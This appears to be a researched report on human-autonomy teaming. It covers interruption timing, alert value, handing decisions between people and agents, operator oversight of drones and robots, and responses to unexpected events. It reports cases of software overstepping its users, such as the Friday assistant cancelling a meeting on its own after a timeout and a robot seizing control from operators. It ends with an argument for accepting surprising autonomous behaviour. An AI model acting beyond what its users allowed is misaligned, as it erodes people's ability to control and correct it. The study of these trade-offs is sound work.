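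Operators may follow an assistant's recommendations without checking them. In NASA's experiment, nine of the ten pilots followed the assistant's recommendation in both missions, and the tenth acted before it arrived. Only half the pilots previewed a play before carrying it out. Following the advice was sensible because it was always right, but for the same reason the experiment can't show whether the pilots would have rejected bad advice. In the earlier experiments with drone photographs and convoy routes, people failed to correct some of the software's mistakes, which gives reason to doubt that they would.

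Even an unreliable assistant might be better than none. Without help, half of NASA's pilots acted on the weather. If they had relied entirely on the assistant, it would have needed to flag only six out of ten such events to do better, and only three out of ten for the battery fault. But this calculation leaves out false alarms, and a mistaken recommendation to bring back all four drones would stop the mapping altogether. It also assumes that the software misses events at random. The software is most likely to miss the kinds of event that its designers didn't foresee, and an operator who has stopped looking, as happens in the out-of-the-loop problem, is less likely to notice them.

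The AgendaManager only displays information, so a wrong ranking can do harm only by misleading the pilot. NASA's assistant also prepares the action, which saves time when the advice is good but removes a chance to reconsider bad advice. To find out how much that matters, researchers would have to give operators some wrong advice after a long run of good advice. The pilots in these two tests used the aid for no more than half an hour at a time, which is too short to show how people would use it after months of finding it reliable.

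## When should an autonomous system interrupt its operator?

Software that has correctly identified the most urgent task still has to choose when to alert the operator to it. Suppose an aircraft in the valley records smoke at the footbridge while the operator is halfway through drawing a new search area. An immediate message could stop a fire crew from driving into the smoke, but the operator might then forget to finish the drawing, leaving part of the hillside unsearched.

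### What an interruption costs

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a 1987 Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit that followed an interruption. Air traffic control called the crew in the middle of their preflight checklist with new taxi instructions and a warning of possible windshear (a sudden change in the wind). The crew never returned to the checklist and took off with the flaps wrongly set. They blamed windshear when the aircraft got into trouble, and crashed a working aircraft.

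Trafton and Monk's *Task Interruptions* divides an interruption into stages. The interruption lag is the time between an alert and the moment the person turns to the new task. The resumption lag is the time the person later needs to work out what they were doing and what comes next, and restart the old task. Suppose an operator takes three seconds to look up from the map, 20 to answer an aircraft and seven to find their place again. The operator loses 30 seconds of work on the map, although the exchange with the aircraft lasts only 20.

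One explanation of the resumption lag, Altmann and Trafton's theory of memory for goals, treats an unfinished task as a memory that fades without use. How easily it comes back to mind depends on its activation:

activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

A goal's activation is ln(n ÷ √T), where n is the number of times the person has recalled the goal and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. An operator who has recalled "finish the eastern boundary" three times in nine seconds has an activation of ln(3 ÷ 3), or 0. After a 27-second interruption, T is 36 and the activation has fallen to ln(3 ÷ 6), or about −0.69. Recalling the goal three more times during the interruption would have kept it at 0. This simple formula works only for periods of up to a few tens of seconds. According to the theory, cues also help, so a half-drawn boundary on the screen makes the goal easier to recall.

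Even very short interruptions cause errors. In an experiment reported by Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick in 2014, people had to keep their place in a repeated sequence of steps. They got the order wrong twice as often immediately after interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, and three times as often after interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds. Operators usually need more than 4.4 seconds to judge a blurred camera image.

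People sometimes never return to an interrupted task. In an office study that Trafton and Monk cite, people resumed interrupted tasks on the same day about 77% of the time. A search operator can't leave the rest until the next day, as an office worker often can.

McFarlane cites research by Speier and colleagues in which interruptions improved performance in some kinds of work, though not on complex or demanding tasks. A message that might help an operator after 20 quiet minutes might harm them during a difficult decision.

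### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane compares four methods of interrupting an operator, using the example of someone who navigates a drone while eight software agents look for information that might affect its mission.

| Method | When an agent gets the operator's attention | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once, and the operator has to pause the navigation | The operator may lose their place |
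| Negotiated | The agent announces that it has something, and the operator chooses when or whether to look | Choosing takes effort, and an urgent message may wait |
| Mediated | Other software judges when to pass the message on | The operator has to supervise that software too |
| Scheduled | At fixed times, such as every 15 minutes | News may be out of date |

*Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1998) reports an experiment in which 36 people played a computer game while a matching task interrupted them under each method. Negotiation was best overall, but immediate interruption was best where small differences in timing were critical. McFarlane's more specific predictions had mixed success. The paper suggests that each method trades one benefit for another.

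The result leaves a designer free to use different methods within one mission. The valley operator could negotiate when to review a possible sighting in an area that is safe from the fire, but receive an immediate warning if a crew is about to reach a bridge in smoke. A 15-minute schedule would suit neither case. If sightings come at random, each would wait seven and a half minutes on average, longer than the six minutes the operator had to find walkers in the upper valley.

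Using different methods for different messages means software has to sort them, which is a form of mediation. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* reports that people returned to their main task significantly faster when software coordinated the interruptions. But if the software sorts a message wrongly, the operator may not know there was anything to negotiate.

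### Helping the operator recover

The easiest way to help operators resume a task after an interruption is to keep their work visible. Trafton and Monk describe observations of office workers who looked back at the screen after an interruption and could roughly work out what they had been doing. An alert that fills the operator's main screen removes this cue. A few seconds' warning before the interruption also helps, because people can use the time to rehearse their next step.

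A cue can also be simple. In one experiment, a blue dot reminding people to do one particular task eliminated the forgetting that interruptions had caused. But the dot always referred to the same task, and an operator with unfinished tasks on four aircraft would need a separate reminder for each, such as a mark on the half-drawn search area.

These aids restore the old task, but on a mission the situation will have changed during the interruption. In 2014, Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings tested an interactive timeline of past events, shown on a side display, in a simulated mission where a commander oversaw a team of drone operators. The timeline let commanders see what had happened during an interruption, and those who had it recovered faster and more accurately. Jei and colleagues' eye-tracking cues brought no clear gain in speed, perhaps because they pointed to single changes and did not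 show how events had unfolded.

### The value of an alert

As a basic rule, a machine should interrupt its operator when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. Suppose an aircraft is about to leave a gully, and there is a 30% chance that the operator knows something that would change the plan and save six minutes of flight. Asking would save an expected 1.8 minutes (0.3 × 6). If the interruption would set the team back by the equivalent of one minute, the aircraft should ask.

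But the machine might do even better to wait. Suppose the operator is on the radio and will finish in two minutes. Interrupting then would lose only 0.3 minutes, but the value of asking would have dropped to 1.4 minutes because the aircraft would have wasted some time. Asking now gains 0.8 minutes and asking later gains 1.1, so the machine has to compare interrupting now with interrupting later, as well as with staying silent.

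*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) applies this idea to software that compares incoming reports with a mission plan. The paper distinguishes the value of information, meaning its usefulness for a decision, from the value of an alert, which also depends on how much the interruption disrupts the user. If the user is busy with something more important, an alert may not be worth sending even when the information is valuable. A fact that the user learned an hour ago has little value as new information, but a reminder may be well worth sending just before a decision that depends on it.

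They built one version for army units with hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and another for small teams of robots. They judged that nobody could calculate exact values for such missions, so the army version sorts alerts into four levels of priority and uses rules that the user can adjust. By default:

- a unit counts as late only after 30 seconds, and as out of position only beyond 150 metres
- after an alert about a friendly unit, the software holds back similar alerts about that unit for 120 seconds, or for 90 seconds if the alert was about an enemy
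- after 12 minutes, the software assumes that the user may have forgotten an alert and no longer treats it as a reason to stay silent.

Alerts that are each worthwhile can still be too many for an operator to handle. In a detailed 90-minute simulation, the software received more than 45,000 events and gave a battalion commander 73 alerts. Wilkins and colleagues and their military experts judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts should not have been sent, and that the software had covered every important situation. But the commander received an alert every 74 seconds on average. If each took 30 seconds, including the time needed to resume the interrupted task, the alerts would take up about 40% of the commander's time.

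The software also had very little information about the user. Apart from general features of the situation, such as the pace of operations, it had only a record of the alerts it had sent, and it treated the user as aware of the recent ones. So if a commander missed the first warning that two friendly units might fire on each other, the software could hold back the next one for two minutes.

### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

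An autonomous system that asks its operator a question also has to decide how long to wait for an answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes this problem in Friday, a software assistant that the researchers gave to members of their group. Friday could reschedule meetings and volunteer people to give talks. The first version learned from examples when to ask its user, but if the user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

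The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time had run out. Another correctly followed a rule it had learned and delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps for passing a decision between person and machine. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide before the agent takes the decision back. A third kind of step, D, changes the team's arrangements to allow more time, for instance by postponing a meeting. In the valley, an aircraft could ask whether a warm shape is a walker, wait, get another aircraft to take over its next task, wait again and then decide for itself.

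To compare strategies, the software calculates a value for each time at which an answer might come. It subtracts a penalty for waiting that long from the expected quality of the decision, then weights the result by the probability of an answer at that time. It also subtracts a penalty for any step that allows more time for an answer.

A simplified example shows when the aircraft should stop waiting. Suppose the operator's decision about the shape is worth 10 points and the aircraft's own decision is worth 6. If the operator has a 20% chance of answering in any given minute, waiting another minute gains 0.8 points on average (20% of the 4-point difference). If each minute of delay loses 0.5 points, the aircraft should keep waiting, however long it has already waited, because the expected gain and the loss are the same every minute. But if the losses are 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.9 points as the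 aircraft nears its battery reserve, it should wait up to two minutes and then decide for itself.

A fixed limit does not adjust for these quantities, which can vary greatly. Scerri and colleagues estimated that people took five minutes on average to answer a message at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a talk. The five-minute limit worked well when Friday's judgement was about as good as the user's, and badly when a mistake would have serious consequences. Extending the time to respond was most useful when the chance of an answer was moderate. Extra time probably won't produce an answer if the chance is very low, and it adds little if the chance is very high because the answer will arrive soon anyway.

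The later version used a Markov decision process, which chooses the best action in each situation by accounting for uncertain future outcomes. Its scoring effectively ruled out delaying a meeting more than three times. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays by themselves. Both people and software used their authority, but these counts don't measure how often the software chose well.

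The operator also needs to know that the limit exists. Otherwise, they may think the aircraft will wait for an answer, leave the question until later, and find that the aircraft has already marked the shape as a rock and flown on.

### Several agents and one person

When several agents share one person, each question can delay the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this problem for software agents that do jobs such as purchasing. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, an agent can search the records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, keep searching or working while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

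Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

Suppose the probability p that the answer is there is 0.6, and the probability α that a search finds it if it is there is 0.5. The first search then has a 0.30 chance of success. After one, two and three failures, the next search's chance falls to 0.21, 0.14 and 0.08, because each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there. At some point another search is no longer worthwhile.

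In the model, an agent with other work to do may question the person sooner than an agent without any. Suppose that sending a question carries a penalty of 1, answering it 1, each period of delay 1 and a search 0.1. The person is available in half of the periods. There is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, where a single search would find it. The expected total penalties are as follows.

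| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Searching takes no working time from an idle agent, but a busy agent has to put off other work to search. If it asks the person instead, it can keep working while the person answers. Asking first therefore carries a slightly lower penalty for the busy agent, but it raises the chance from 50% to 75% that the person has to answer. The advantage is fragile, because searching first would be better if the penalty for sending a question were really a little more than 1.1 instead of 1.

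The order in which the person should answer questions also depends on the whole set. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the person is always available but can answer only one question per period.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only tasks A and B, it is best to answer A first, for a total penalty of 6.10 compared with 6.14 if B is first. When task C is added, it is best to answer B first, for a total of 7.36 compared with 7.65 if A is first, although A and B have not changed. A will probably be resolved without the operator while the operator deals with B, which leaves the operator free for C. If the operator answered A first, B and C would probably both have to wait. Software that scores each task separately will rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it cannot choose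 the best first task in both.

Wang and colleagues solve this by calculating exactly what penalty each task would incur with a person to itself, and what penalty each pair would incur if they shared one. The sharing penalty is the pair's penalty minus the sum of the two separate penalties. Suppose the person is available half the time, and two tasks with penalties of 4 and 1 per period of delay need only the person's answer. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the sharing penalty is 2. The software adds up these sharing penalties when it compares plans.

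In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking the most urgent question, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

Most of this saving came from weighing searches against questions, and little of it came from the prices. A version that ignored the prices cost only about 1% more on average than the full method. The prices saved more as the number of tasks grew, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

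Another test of the method used language-model agents that chose suppliers and a scripted person who answered their questions. The method had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other methods in one. The agents made no mistakes, so the test couldn't show what happens when an agent misreads a record.

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, that agents never act on a guess, and that the software has all the correct probabilities. It also assumes that the person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next. When the researchers set the software's estimate of availability too low, its cost was at most 10% above the minimum. The model assigns the same cost to each period of delay, which suits purchasing better than the valley fire, where a minute's delay may do little harm until the fire reaches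 the bridge.

### A robot that learned when to ask

People don't always give useful answers, and *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published the study in November. The robot in the study explores unfamiliar places such as tunnels. When it gets stuck or goes over the same ground again, an operator can help by marking a point on the map for it to drive to.

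The software receives the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert and maps of nearby obstacles. From these it learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with help. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which favours actions that earn more reward, on records of 134 simulated missions. The reward worked as follows:

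- The robot gained 1 point whenever it explored new ground and lost 1 when it didn't.
- If it asked for help and the operator's guidance led to progress, it earned 1 + 10 ÷ (1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the additional area explored. If the guidance led to no progress, it lost 1.
- If it asked and nobody helped, it lost 1 if it got going again by itself and gained 1 if it stayed stuck.

The reward formula gives between 6 and 11 points for any successful request, so exploring an extra 5 square metres scores almost as much as exploring 50. It also has no term for what the operator is doing. The policy therefore learns when help is likely to work, but not whether the operator is busy with something more important.

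Three simpler policies served as baselines. The threshold policy asked for help if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The score policy asked when the robot's predicted progress was low without help and high enough with it. LinUCB learned whether asking for help or continuing alone was better in each situation, without planning for later steps. In simulation, a model of novice or expert behaviour supplied the help.

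| Policy | Area with novice help (m²) | Area with expert help (m²) | Recovery time with novice help (seconds) | Recovery time with expert help (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 190 | 199 | 101 | 71 |
| Score | 205 | 219 | 64 | 44 |
| LinUCB | 206 | 224 | 57 | 39 |
| Learned policy | 217 | 232 | 41 | 29 |

The learned policy did best on every measure, but LinUCB came within about 5% of it on area. The simulated operators also answered immediately, which real operators often don't do.

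Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors. In each of three 10-minute sessions, they also had to check the labels the robot gave to objects.

| Average result | No alerts | Threshold | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
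| Workload score (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The differences in area, alerts and workload were statistically significant, but those in trust were not. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of eight useful alerts and nine useless ones per session under the threshold policy, and seven useful and four useless under the learned policy. The learned policy therefore achieved its gain mainly by sending fewer useless alerts.

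This is good evidence that a robot can time its interruptions better than a simple rule would. But the test on the real robot included only the weakest of the three simpler policies for comparison, so it can't show whether LinUCB would have done nearly as well with less effort. The test also involved only one robot, whereas with four aircraft, a policy would have to consider what the other three need.

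### When people step in without being asked

The training data came from an earlier CSIRO study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, January 2026). In that study, 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and five experts) watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation from each intervention to see how much the robot would have explored.

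Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediates and experts. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experts gave it more time to recover on its own. After the intervention, the robot covered significantly more ground with experts and intermediates than by itself, but not with novices. In one tunnel, it did better alone than with human help.

Novices did not seem to realise this. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts (6.8) and well above the intermediates (4.2), although only 19 people gave a rating. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help explicitly. A robot that asks at the right time could therefore help novices be more patient, like the experts, provided they are willing to wait for the request.

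The study has several weaknesses. It included only five experts, and people who knew they had only one chance to step in may have saved it. The statistical analysis also treated each person's four runs as if they came from different people, which makes the differences between the groups look more certain than they are.

### Too many alerts or too few

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many needless alerts that they begin to ignore them. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. Designers often accept false alarms because missing a real emergency is much worse, but this reasoning assumes people will keep responding to alarms.

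Suppose 20 real problems arise during a long search. A cautious setting catches 19 of them but sends 136 alerts, 86% of them false. If the operator has started ignoring alerts and acts on only 60%, he or she handles about 11 problems. A stricter setting catches only 16 problems but sends 25 alerts, and an operator who acts on 95% of those handles about 15. The cautious setting would be better if the operator still acted on 90% of its alerts, since he or she would then handle about 17 problems.

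The right setting therefore depends on how quickly people stop responding to alerts. Wilkins and colleagues had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would harm a user's performance, so they deliberately erred towards sending too many. The CSIRO sessions with the real robot were too short to settle the question, because an operator who tolerates 17 alerts in ten minutes may not tolerate that rate for a whole shift.

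Sending no alerts also causes problems. In the same CSIRO test, people reported the highest workload when the robot sent no alerts, because they had to keep checking on it. An operator who hears nothing also can't tell whether an aircraft has found nothing, has lost its link or has classed its information as not worth an interruption. A brief status indicator that the operator can check at any time would help distinguish these cases without another alert.

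Researchers have to count both the alerts a system sent and the events that should have caused an alert but didn't in order to see both risks. If they counted only the alerts, a robot that asked for help once in an hour and got it would have a 100% success rate, even if it spent the rest of the hour stuck against a wall.

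## How do human-autonomy teams handle unexpected events?

When an operator sees something unexpected, the right response depends on its cause. The world may have changed, the machine may have failed, or the machine may have done something correct that the operator didn't foresee. All three could happen in a single afternoon of the valley search.

| | The wind changes | A battery gauge sticks | An aircraft turns for home early |
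|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Two aircraft slow down, and smoke drifts across their route home | The gauge has read 60% for four minutes | The aircraft leaves its gully nine minutes ahead of the plan |
| Diagnosis | Both aircraft are slow, so a fault in one of them is unlikely | The other three batteries have drained normally | The operator asks why, and the software shows a headwind that will double the flight home |
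| Response | The software replans the routes, and the operator warns the fire crews | The operator ignores the gauge and brings the aircraft home by the clock | The operator lets it go |
| Recovery | The team lists the ground it still has to search | Another aircraft takes over the gully, and a technician replaces the gauge | The operator checks whether the other aircraft should turn back early too |

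Diagnosis is often the hardest step. On the operator's map, an aircraft that turns back because of a headwind looks the same as one that turns back because of a faulty sensor. An operator who mistakes a good decision to avoid the headwind for a fault will order the aircraft back into the gully and may lose it, while one who doesn't recognise a sensor fault will needlessly lose nine minutes of searching.

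Researchers use the term automation surprise when a machine does something its user didn't expect, whether or not the machine was right. A common cause is a mode error, in which the user thinks the machine is in one mode when it is in another. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, give the example of an autopilot that disconnects without the crew knowing, as happened to the Eastern Air Lines crew near Miami.

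### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and readiness that comes from watching a machine do the work. An operator who suddenly has to take over an aircraft must first work out where it is and what task it was carrying out. They may also have lost the skill to fly it by hand.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation" that lead to this problem. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. The operator then has to watch for mistakes by a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. People are also poor at watching for events that rarely happen. When one does happen, the operator must handle an unusual problem using skills that have faded from lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that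 the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Mica Endsley calls a related difficulty the automation conundrum. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the problem that more reliable automation makes operators less vigilant and less aware of what the system is doing, and so less able to intervene when they have to.

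The conundrum can cancel out an improvement in software. Suppose an aircraft gets into serious trouble on ten of every 100 flights, and an alert operator saves it nine times out of ten, so the team loses one aircraft. Better software then cuts the number of troubled flights to two, but the operator has stopped watching closely and saves only half of them, so the team still loses one aircraft in 100 flights. If the operator had stayed as alert as before, the team would have lost one in 500.

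Operators also need time to re-engage. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they took control. A search aircraft flying at 15 metres per second would cover about 400 metres in that time, a long way in a narrow valley.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over more of a job or took over later stages of it. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

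Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of 1 means a measure always rises with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always falls.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
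| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when people had to do the job themselves. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

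The effect looked strongest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the valley, that is the difference between software that highlights a warm shape and software that decides which aircraft should inspect it. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over from a failed system is a serious concern.

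The −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. Only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both of those experiments. The overall result for breakdowns is also mixed, with five of the nine experiments finding harm. The probability of that overall result arising by chance was 3%, but the test looked for an effect only in the expected direction. Testing for an effect in either direction would give about 6%.

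David Kaber, who has run several such experiments, raised concerns about their inconsistent results and about how useful the trade-off is to designers. Christopher Wickens, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of these concerns.

More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that cannot be inferred from their parts. In 2020 they reported that the trade-off did not appear in their own studies of complex work in a simulated nuclear power plant.

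The meta-analysis is good evidence that a system can look excellent until it fails, so engineers should test it both with and without failures. It is weaker evidence for any particular level of autonomy. Rebensky and colleagues' results with four drones are consistent with the meta-analysis, though, since people corrected fewer of the software's errors under veto than under consent.

### When the operator and the robot both take control

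A machine that protects itself can cause a different kind of trouble, because its safety routine may start while the operator is steering. Tessier and Dehais analyse such cases in terms of authority, meaning one party's ability to control something, such as a robot's movement, at the expense of another. They distinguish three degrees of it:

- With access, a party can use the controls to pursue a goal.
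- With pre-emption, it can also take them from the other party.
- With a control guarantee, the other party cannot take them back.

If the operator and the robot both have pre-emption, each can keep taking control from the other indefinitely.

Researchers at ISAE, the French aeronautics and space institute, staged an unexpected event in an experiment where people supervised a ground robot that searched for targets. When the robot found a target, they took manual control to identify it through the robot's camera. At that moment the experimenter triggered a battery fault, and the robot's safety procedure began to take it back to base. On the screen, the battery icon changed from green to orange, the control mode blinked and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared.

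Nine of the 13 participants missed all of this. Eye tracking showed that they hadn't looked at any of the three signs. They kept trying to steer the robot towards the target even though it was attempting to return home. Psychologists call this perseveration, which means persisting with a goal after it has stopped making sense. It is associated with attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates so hard on one thing that they don't notice even alarms. Tessier and Dehais cite a report in which France's air accident investigators attributed more than 40% of casualties in light aircraft crashes to tunnelling.

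Saghafian and colleagues write that a person overseeing a machine needs both enough knowledge to understand what it is doing and the power to intervene. The nine participants could intervene, but they lacked the knowledge to understand what the machine was doing.

A fourth alarm would probably have had the same result as the other three. In a second experiment, with 11 people, the display instead replaced the camera picture for four seconds with a message about the battery and the return to base. Nine immediately let the robot go. The other two said they had understood the conflict but thought they could finish before the battery ran out.

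Those two participants disagreed with the robot, and no display can settle that, so someone has to decide beforehand whose decision takes priority. In the valley, the operator might be able to override an aircraft until it reaches its 10-minute reserve, after which the aircraft would have guaranteed control of its flight home. That rule protects the aircraft, but it would also stop an operator from sacrificing one to keep sight of a walker in danger. A team that might want that option should keep a way to override the rule.

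The comparison between the two experiments is rough because both were small and they used separate groups. Blanking the picture could also be dangerous if the operator were steering between trees. It would be safer to blank it only for people who had stopped looking elsewhere, which the researchers tried to detect from heart rate and how much of the screen a person looked at. They illustrate the method with two people. The method's warning level stayed high throughout for the person who never noticed the conflict, and fell within about ten seconds for the person who resolved it. But it had also risen to high for the second person during ordinary manual control, before the conflict began, so software that relied on it might blank the screen of somebody who was simply concentrating.

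### Making a teammate fail on purpose

Nancy Cooke's group used its drone photography task to study how a whole team copes with failure. Two people worked as navigator and photographer with a pilot they believed was synthetic but who was actually a trained experimenter. The researchers then introduced three kinds of failure: some displays stopped working, the pilot gave wrong information or took wrong actions, and an apparent cyberattack hijacked the pilot. The team had to notice each problem and work around it.

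In a 2019 account of these experiments, Mustafa Demir and colleagues reported that teams that overcame the failures had flexible but stable patterns of communication. Teams with a rigid pattern tend to send the same messages in the same order, even when a display has gone blank and someone needs information from a different person. Teams with erratic communication have no normal pattern, so they find it harder to notice when a teammate starts to behave oddly.

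The finding supports the view that coordination lies partly in a team's messages, but it doesn't show that flexibility caused the recoveries. More capable people may both communicate more flexibly and solve problems better. A person playing a machine can also follow a script for each failure, whereas real software can fail in ways nobody has scripted.

### When does stepping in help?

The best field evidence comes from CSIRO's team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots explored tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces and had to locate hidden objects to within five metres. The team tied for the top score in 2021. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) then recreated the task at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane to see how much the operator had contributed.

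Two expert operators, each with about 100 runs behind them, took part in 12 runs of 30 minutes. Each run had 16 objects and three or four robots. In half the runs, the operator could redirect or steer the robots at any time. In the other half, the operator launched them and could then only confirm the objects they reported. The run-by-run lists give these numbers of objects found:

| Pair of runs | Operator could step in | Robots explored alone |
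|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the robots' total as 81, which seems to include two objects found too late to count. The operators helped on either figure, but most of the difference comes from one pair of runs. Without that pair, the totals are 76 with operators and 72 without. Those runs were on the second course, where the researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap. A robot working alone got through the gap but then stopped because its software generated no further task. The operator, who could only watch, said that a couple of waypoints would probably have solved the problem.

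The operators were therefore most valuable as a safeguard. In three of the six pairs they added nothing to the score, and in one they doubled it. They steered robots directly for only about two minutes per run on average. For most of the mission they guided the robots by setting priorities, and the robots worked out the details.

Operators responded more slowly to reported objects when they could control the robots. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at an object, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds without control, and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Some of this gap may be due to practice, because each operator did the run with full control first and already knew the course the second time. Operators also rated the runs with control as significantly more demanding.

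Interviews with the operators suggest that stepping in was worthwhile when they sent robots to promising areas that the software had left until late, got them through tight spaces, or kept them away from ground where they might fall. Other interventions had little to do with the mission. One operator reported wanting to intervene more on a day when trouble with the robots had worsened the operator's mood. In an earlier run in a cave, operators who lacked confidence in the robots took manual control, and the robots rolled over and were damaged.

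A few interventions can still take up a lot of the operator's time. Biggie and Heckman, in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, report that another team in the Challenge, from the University of Colorado, operated with minimal human intervention overall, but two critical interventions took up 14 minutes of its 60-minute prize run.

People who know when to step in may still give a poor instruction. In the CSIRO study of people watching a simulated robot, Jiang and colleagues found that most participants, whatever their experience, placed their waypoint close to the robot. But experts directed the robot away from the trouble, while novices and people with intermediate experience often sent it on a detour. In one scenario, these less experienced participants directed it into the narrow tunnel where it was going to get stuck.

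The same study shows why some failures are hard to detect. In the scenario where the robot did better alone, it made good progress until near the end, then chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short one it hadn't. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. The mistake is harder to spot than a robot stuck against a wall, because a robot driving through explored tunnels still looks as if it is working.

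### A fixed routine or a free choice?

An operator can't step in if the radio link fails, so the aircraft has to act on its own. Traditionally, it follows a lost-link routine, a fixed set of actions that people have approved in advance. A simple routine is to climb to a set height, fly back to the launch point and land.

Newer systems allow some variation in how they respond to unexpected events. *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues, 2024) describes Valkyrie, an experimental Norwegian drone swarm. Each drone continuously checks its own systems and has fail-safe behaviours for a lost link, a low battery or straying outside its area, and these responses can differ between missions. A valley operator could have an aircraft land at once if it loses its link near the fire crews' helicopters, but return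 by itself if it is over empty hillside.

A system that chooses its own response to an unexpected event has more options than one that follows a fixed routine. Suppose an aircraft flies behind a ridge and loses its link to the operator with eight minutes of searching left. A fixed routine would send it home and waste those minutes. A system that chooses for itself might climb until the link returns and then resume the search, or keep following a walker it had just found. The operator, who expected it to come home, would see it reappear somewhere else.

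Major Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, thinks operators should learn to expect surprises from autonomous aircraft and judge them on their merits. He was the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, one of the service's new combat drones. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) writes that crews following existing procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, which makes sense for software that only follows explicit rules. He argues that this habit would waste the main advantage of autonomous aircraft, which is that they can find good solutions their operators hadn't thought of.

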